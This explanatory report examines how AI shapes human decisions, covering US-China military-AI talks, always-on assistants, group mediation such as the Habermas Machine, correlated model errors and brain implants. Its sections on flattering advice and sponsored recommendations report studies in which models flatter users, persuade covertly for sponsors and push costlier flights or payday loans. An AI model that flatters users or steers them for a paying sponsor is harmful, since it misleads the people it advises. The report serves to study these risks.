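### What the United States and China have agreed

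In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the wording. The statement covers only the decision itself, so it leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret warnings, estimate intent and rank a president's options.

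Even this was hard to achieve. At talks in Switzerland earlier in 2024, Chinese officials had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for restrictions as a trap.

President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they formally established it, scheduled the next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government appears to have announced by late November that the exchange took place. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and considers them confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

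The incident channel is the closest the two countries have come to the exchange's pause. In Payne's games, the player who suffered an accident knew it was one, but the opponent saw only an aggressive move. A channel would let a government explain that its software had malfunctioned, though this would help only if the other side believed it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing those reports on.

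Such a channel is also useful only if both sides keep answering. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended a military hotline just when the two forces most needed one. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a new working group of defence officials met for the first time on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the American side gave no details of any agreements.

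On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on AI or nuclear forces alone.

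Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but the claim comes from the American side. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

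*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The words "major" and "involved" could mean almost anything. A president would be involved whether they had two minutes to approve the first option on a machine's list or spent an hour asking what was missing from it.

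## Personal assistants that are always on

Many people already ask an AI whether to apologise to a friend or leave a partner. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30 per cent of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and another in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used one for relationship advice. Most of these people open a chatbot, ask a question and close it, whereas a continuous assistant can raise the subject without being asked.

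### The parts of an assistant

An assistant's language model does not remember earlier conversations by itself. The software around it saves past chats or short notes, such as "turned down two jobs because of the commute". When something new happens, the software searches these records and adds the closest matches to the text the model receives. Old notes can mislead the model, so a woman who hated commuting when her son was a baby may still get advice based on that note after he has started school.

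An assistant with access to a user's mail, messages and calendar gets facts that she would not think to type. Glasses or a pendant with a microphone and camera also record her conversations and surroundings, including people who never agreed to be recorded. The assistant can still lack information that matters for its advice. If she complains about her boss and her boredom at work only on walks with her sister, when the device is at home, the assistant has a detailed record of her commute but no record of these complaints.

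The software also needs a rule for when to interrupt. A sensible rule compares the expected benefit of a message with the cost of the disturbance:

**interrupt if chance of helping × benefit > cost of interrupting**

A reminder with a 10 per cent chance of saving a user a £50 fee is worth £5 on average. That may justify interrupting her when she is relaxing at home, but not during an interview. The provider can measure whether she opened the message more easily than how much it helped her, and a rule tuned to open rates will favour messages that are hard to ignore.

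Finally, permissions determine whether the assistant may only read, may draft replies, or may send them and spend money without asking.

Companies have launched all of these parts. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats, released an agent that could operate websites, and introduced Pulse, which prepares a morning briefing from past chats and any email or calendar the user connects. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, on sale since 2023, include a camera, microphones and an assistant. Humane began shipping an AI pin in April 2024, but customers lost the assistant when the company shut down its service in February 2025. These launches do not show how many people use all the parts together.

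### One job offer

Suppose the woman whose assistant sent her the train times gets the job. The offer arrives by email on Thursday, and she has until Monday to reply. The assistant detects the email, finds its notes about commuting and puts the commute at the top of its summary. It lists accepting, declining and asking for more money as her options, but omits asking to work from home two days a week, which would cut her commuting by 40 per cent.

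The assistant has already drafted a reply, which she can send with one tap. If the draft accepts the offer, refusing takes more effort than agreeing. The assistant can also choose when to show her the draft, such as on a delayed train on Thursday evening or after a good night's sleep on Saturday. It can accurately describe the journey as 40 minutes each way or as nearly seven hours a week.

She accepts. On Tuesday she asks the assistant whether she made a mistake. It replies that she made the right choice for herself. This is comforting, but it may stop her from calling her old employer, who would have let her stay if she had asked that week.

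A friend might influence her in any of these ways, but would rarely also write the reply or keep the records she would need to check the advice. Researchers have tested several of these influences separately, but not yet the whole sequence in one person's life.

### Flattering advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum voters had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 per cent of cases. Reddit voters can be wrong too, since they hear only one side of the dispute, as the chatbots do.

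The researchers then tested whether such replies change what people intend to do. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the flattering reply were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10 per cent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and made them 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right.

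Participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so they may be rewarding flattery without meaning to.

Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. Everyone in these experiments received advice from an AI, so the results don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a friend who takes your side. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. This suggests that an assistant could improve by bringing up that point of view, which it could do without taking a side.

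### Accepting answers without checking

People also follow AI advice when it does not flatter them. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that, like this one, have a tempting wrong answer.

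In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

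The same figures also support using the chatbot. It was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51 per cent, which is better than working alone. If they behaved the same way with other chatbots, they would score as well with one that was right only 36 per cent of the time as they would alone. Real chatbots do far better than that on easy questions, so accepting an answer is often reasonable. But people were poor at recognising the answers they should reject. Having the chatbot also raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, about twice as much as it raised their average score.

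Money and feedback helped people catch errors. In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. People seldom get such feedback in everyday life. The woman with the job offer won't know for months whether she chose well, and she will never know how the other choice would have turned out.

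In the second experiment, time pressure made frequent chatbot users less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They got 20 per cent right with unlimited time, but only 12 per cent with a 30-second limit.

According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their seven puzzles cannot establish that, because each has one correct answer and a wrong one that looks right, whereas a person choosing between jobs has to decide what she wants.

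### Persuasion in conversation

An assistant can also change what a person wants by arguing with her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments totalling 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, an AI or a human tried to persuade participants of a position on a British policy question. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

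Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after practising against it.

The AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at judging those claims, as the share that were false had almost no relation to whether people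 thought their partner had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But an assistant can return to a subject every morning, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

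The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade strangers who were paid to take part. An assistant without such instructions would probably persuade less. The added effect of its stored memory is harder to predict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only a small effect. So the assistant might be able to talk the woman into the job with a long list of plausible facts about it, without knowing her personality.

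She knows more about her own life than most people know about a policy. But the AI still had an advantage over human persuaders among participants who already knew more about the issue, though it was somewhat smaller (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

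Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Risk was higher in conversations on personal subjects. About 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some type, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude wrote the messages and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

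These rates measure risk, and many of the flagged conversations may have done no harm. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate of harm is probably higher, because a person who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it could not measure dependence that builds up over a year.

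Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because the 8 per cent figure depends on the boundary between "mild" and "moderate", which are only one level apart.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, which fits the experiments on flattery. The share of risky conversations in that set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving feedback.

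### Whether people lose skills

People who rely on an assistant for a task may get worse at doing it alone. Sharma and colleagues argue that this loss of skill need not matter, since someone with satellite navigation no longer needs to know how to steer by the stars. The loss does matter if the assistant fails or if the person is supposed to be checking its work.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had done without this help. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*,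 a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

That looks like a loss of skill, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier.

Only a large change in the mix of patients could explain the whole fall in detection. In Norwegian data, doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer and in 30 per cent of those who came with symptoms. In a clinic that saw only these two groups, the share of surveillance patients would have to drop by about 22 percentage points to lower detection by six points. The Polish researchers also adjusted for several differences and still found lower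 detection after the software arrived. A real loss of skill is therefore plausible, but better studies are needed to test for it.

The Norwegian data come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
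|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill after the AI was removed. Their result does not rule out a loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a rate as low as about 23 per cent. The software hadn't improved these doctors' detection while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

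AI may affect trainees differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six people. A stronger test would randomly assign many doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have all of them work without it.

### What a good assistant could do

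The first argument for continuous assistants is that they give people better information. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found better detection while the AI is on, although it isn't yet clear that this prevents deaths. In everyday life, an assistant that has read a contract can point out a notice period that the user missed.

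For some disabled people the gain could be much larger. A blind man can have his glasses read him a letter from the bank, so he doesn't have to show his balance to a neighbour. A woman with memory loss after a stroke can ask whether she has already taken her tablets. Without an assistant, they often have to rely on another person, who also influences what they choose, or go without help. The same features are also riskier for them, because a user who can't read the letter or remember taking the tablets has fewer ways to notice a mistake.

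An assistant could also protect people from impulsive choices. Someone who tends to shop late at night could tell it to hold any purchase over £100 until the morning. The delay would give her time to deliberate, and she would have chosen the rule herself when she was calm. If the provider had set the rule, or if she couldn't change it, the delay would be closer to supervision. The delay would also be a nuisance if she needed to book an emergency flight at night.

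All these benefits depend on the assistant working for its user. A shop that sponsors the assistant would rather she bought tonight.

### When the provider earns from the choice

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million from them within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Selling advertisements gives a company a reason to let payment change its advice. This does not mean that the company does so, but users might not notice if it did.

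In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which.

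| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22 per cent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 15 per cent when it hid its purpose. Hiding its purpose made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

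The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. This is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure, because a reader learns from a label that someone paid for the recommendation, but not what an unpaid adviser would have said.

The experiment did little harm. The books were free, and the researchers had picked the sponsored ones at random, so those were probably as good as the others on average. About the same share of participants in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. After they learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had persuaded them. A real sponsor, by contrast, may be paying because its product is worse or more expensive.

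Maier and colleagues tested that situation on 12 models, without human participants. They told each model that it worked for a travel site with sponsors, then showed it two flights on similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0 per cent for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

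This defence is easy for anyone to use. It works less well with an assistant that speaks without being asked, because the user has to realise she is making a choice before she can ask for a comparison. A table also helps only if it includes the better option, and the models in this test were given both flights.

In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders and had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models mentioned payday loans in all 200 attempts, and the open models did so in 95.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, so they may have included some warnings against the loans, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested this was uncommon. A comparison table would not protect this user, because every loan in it might be a bad idea.

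Users therefore can't reliably tell help from steering by looking at one recommendation. Suppose a recruiter pays the assistant's provider whenever a user accepts a job. "You would be home by half past six" may be true, and an assistant that wasn't steering the woman might have sent the same message. An auditor could test whether the fee affects the advice by running her job offer through the assistant many times, with and without the fee. The woman can't make this comparison because she receives only one version. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders would also find such an audit difficult without access to the system's objectives, constraints and logs, which the provider holds.

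## One AI adviser shared by a group

If nine people all ask the same AI for advice, one mistake can mislead them all, whereas if each asks a different friend, a friend who is wrong usually misleads only one of them. But a shared adviser can also do things for a group that separate advisers cannot, such as finding a compromise that nobody in the group had thought of.

### Four jobs for a shared adviser

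Suppose the nine board members of a housing co-operative have to decide whether to patch or replace a leaking roof, and one of them is away. An AI could do four jobs for them.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the discussion | What members said or wrote | An account of their views | Any member whose view is missing or distorted |
| Mediating between positions | Each member's position and reasons | A statement that most might accept | Any member, by criticising it or voting against it |
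| Recommending a decision | Costs, facts and the board's aims | "Replace the roof" | Members with the time and knowledge to check it |
| Speaking or voting for the absent member | Her instructions and past views | A speech or vote in her name | Mainly the absent member, often too late |

A member can easily spot a bad summary of her own remarks, but she may need a second builder's estimate to challenge the AI's recommendation. If the AI predicts how an absent member would have voted, nobody in the room can be sure it is right. These tasks also overlap in practice. For example, a summary that opens with the cost of a new roof and mentions the damp in its last line is close to a recommendation.

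### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people who never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

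1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write a set of candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. The software counts these predicted rankings as votes and selects the statements that do best.
4. The participants rank the statements they receive, and each privately criticises the winner.
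5. The software writes and selects revised statements using the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The software's voting method favours compromises. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try 16 in local elections first. Counting only first choices gives a tie between the two larger camps. A ranked method can compare the statements in pairs. If both camps have the local trial as their second choice, it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first.

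The participants can reject any statement they see, but they never see the candidates that lost in the simulated vote.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

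This is a modest result. The human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth group. It did not rise in groups that only read each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. An AI mediator may not have been necessary, since views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

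An AI assistant can improve a political discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), one person in a divisive political chat had an assistant that suggested wording, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The partners of people with the assistant reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but policy positions did not measurably change.

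The Habermas Machine did not appear to produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average. Measured by how closely the texts matched, minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence that views moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Separate groups may have found the same arguments convincing, or the software they shared may have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between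 which way the statements leaned and which way people moved. That is reassuring, but their measure might miss subtler influences, such as giving one side's argument more memorable wording.

### Criticisms and plans for larger groups

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, target and counting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In the voting-age example, a system with a different target could have explained clearly why the two camps disagree, which might be more useful to a parliament than a compromise. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record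 of a disagreement.

The machine also does not check facts. If all five participants wrongly believe that 16-year-olds cannot legally work, their agreed statement may repeat the error. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this online one did not.

People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the assembly no longer represents the public, even if the software treats everyone who takes part fairly.

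*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses what would have to change before governments could use such a system with large groups. The predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would in effect make their votes less reliable. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

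Checking the result gets harder as the group grows. The opinions in the original experiments averaged 65 words, so 1,000 of them would run to 65,000 words, more than four hours of reading. Anyone checking whether the software had invented an opinion would have to read them all. The 2026 paper proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. A participant could check her own table's statement in a few minutes. But if every table's statement left out a view held by two of its members, the final statement would omit a view held by 200 people.

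### AI delegates

An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the attention this requires as the remaining limit and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

The Habermas Machine already contains something like a delegate, because it predicts how each person would vote. But each person then sees the result and can object to it, a check that would be lost if a delegate cast the final vote.

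Suppose the absent board member has opposed every large expense for three years. Her delegate votes against a new roof, but she would have supported it after hearing the engineer report that the beams were rotting. The delegate could change its position during the meeting, but it would have to predict which arguments would have persuaded her. If it predicts her vote correctly 90 per cent of the time and the board votes 40 times a year, it will vote differently from how she would have about four times a year. On a divided board, one of those votes could decide the result. The board could reduce this risk by letting the delegate speak but not vote, or by giving her a day to cancel its vote.

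If all nine board members sent delegates that ran on the same language model, their nine votes might reflect little more than one opinion.

### Why many minds can count as few

Groups often make better decisions than individuals because their members make different mistakes. If each of the nine board members has a 70 per cent chance of being right about the roof, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

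This benefit shrinks when people tend to make the same mistakes. For judgements that a group averages, such as estimates of a cost, statisticians can approximate how many independent opinions the group really has:

**effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. For nine people and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.6. At this correlation, adding people hardly helps. Even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.7.

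The formula compares how much the group's average varies with and without the correlation. Suppose each member's estimate of the roof's cost has a typical error of £9,000. Averaging nine independent estimates reduces the typical error to £3,000, but averaging nine estimates with a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to about £7,200. The formula assumes that all members are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation.

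It does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how often particular combinations of people are wrong together. If five of the nine members always adopt the AI's answer, the board is right exactly as often as the AI, because those five form a majority. If only three adopt it and the other six still judge independently, the board is right about 82 per cent of the time when the AI's accuracy is 70 per cent.

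A shared adviser can still be worth having if it is accurate enough. A board that always copies an AI with 95 per cent accuracy does better than a board of nine independent members who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The drawback is clearer when many boards face the same question. If 1,000 boards decide independently with 90 per cent accuracy, about 100 will get it wrong, and the other boards' decisions can alert them to the mistake. If all 1,000 copy the same AI, they will probably all be right, but there is a one in 20 chance that they will all be wrong.

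### Whether several AIs give a second opinion

Consulting several AIs helps less than it seems to, because different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from public leaderboards and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so improving the models may not make them better checks on each other.

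An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about eight would have picked the most popular one. On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 models picked the same wrong option. Some of these seven questions might have errors in the answer key, since a wrong key would also produce near-unanimous "wrong" answers.

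*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how this affects a majority vote. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models had made independent errors and each had been only 70 per cent accurate, their majority vote would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a user who did not know the answer could not tell which model to believe.

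The 87 per cent cannot be used as r in the formula, because it leaves out the questions that some models got right. The studies also tested models, not groups of people using them, and a board member who has seen the roof may know something that no model does.

Shared AI can also narrow the ideas a group starts with. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, even though it made the collection less varied. The writers worked alone on fiction, so the experiment does not show how much variety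 a board would lose in its ideas for paying for a roof.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella and promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. He also said the government was not delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). A law lecturer told the newspaper that Diella's purpose was to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they met the requirements.

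Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees that had made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister, but the Constitutional Court rejected their case in a ruling published in November 2026. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), the court found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and is not a member of the government. The court added that using technology cannot transfer a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains accountable for how it is used. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

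Diella therefore has no legal authority, but it could still influence decisions. If the software excluded a bidder and an official signed the list without reading it, the software would in effect have made the decision. There is little sign that this happened in its first year. As late as October 2026, a minister said that the use of AI in public procurement would begin that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns will be able to check the procurement process by hand (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*).

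People still write the tender rules that the technology applies, so a tender can be rigged even if, as Rama has argued, technology has no friends to favour. For example, if an official demands ten years' experience with a machine that only one company owns, the software can apply the rule correctly and disqualify every other bidder. El País reports that prosecutors placed the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a corruption investigation that includes allegations of bid-rigging.

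### Titles and influence elsewhere

Other AI "politicians" have had even less power. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes a petition to put the voice assistant Alisa on the ballot for Russia's 2018 presidential election. The petition's organiser does not appear to have submitted the candidacy.

Companies have made similar announcements. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board, but it was not legally a director. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company introduced an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer. Such an observer can still influence decisions if directors rely on its analysis, but outsiders would need the board's papers to find out whether they do.

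An AI can influence a government without an official role or formal approval. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. The public would not normally know which decisions their advice affected. If his ministers and the opposition asked the same chatbot, they might all overlook the same option and take their agreement as a sign that it wasn't worth considering.

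## Implants that read the brain and AI that completes the intention

A person using a chatbot has to type or speak before the AI can respond. A brain-computer interface can remove that step. These devices record brain activity to control a machine, stimulate the brain, or do both. Those that record already let some paralysed people type, play games and move robotic arms. AI turns the noisy brain signals into letters or movements and fills in what the signals leave out.

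### From electrodes to text

Many people who cannot move their hands can still try to, and the attempt changes the electrical activity of the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Implanted electrodes pick up this activity, and software called a decoder, trained on the person's own attempts, estimates which movement they tried to make. Any movement can stand for any command. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a man who presses the square button on a games controller by imagining a tap of his ring finger.

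The academic consortium BrainGate described its latest typing system in March 2026. Two participants attempted 30 different finger movements, and a decoder turned each into a key on a virtual keyboard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*. A language model then corrected the letters. If a woman's attempted keystroke could be either R or T, which are adjacent on the keyboard, the model can use the surrounding words to choose between them. After "I fed the ca", it chooses T, because "fed the cat" is a more common phrase than "fed the car". But if she is writing "I drove the cat to the vet", the model may choose "car", at least until she types "vet".

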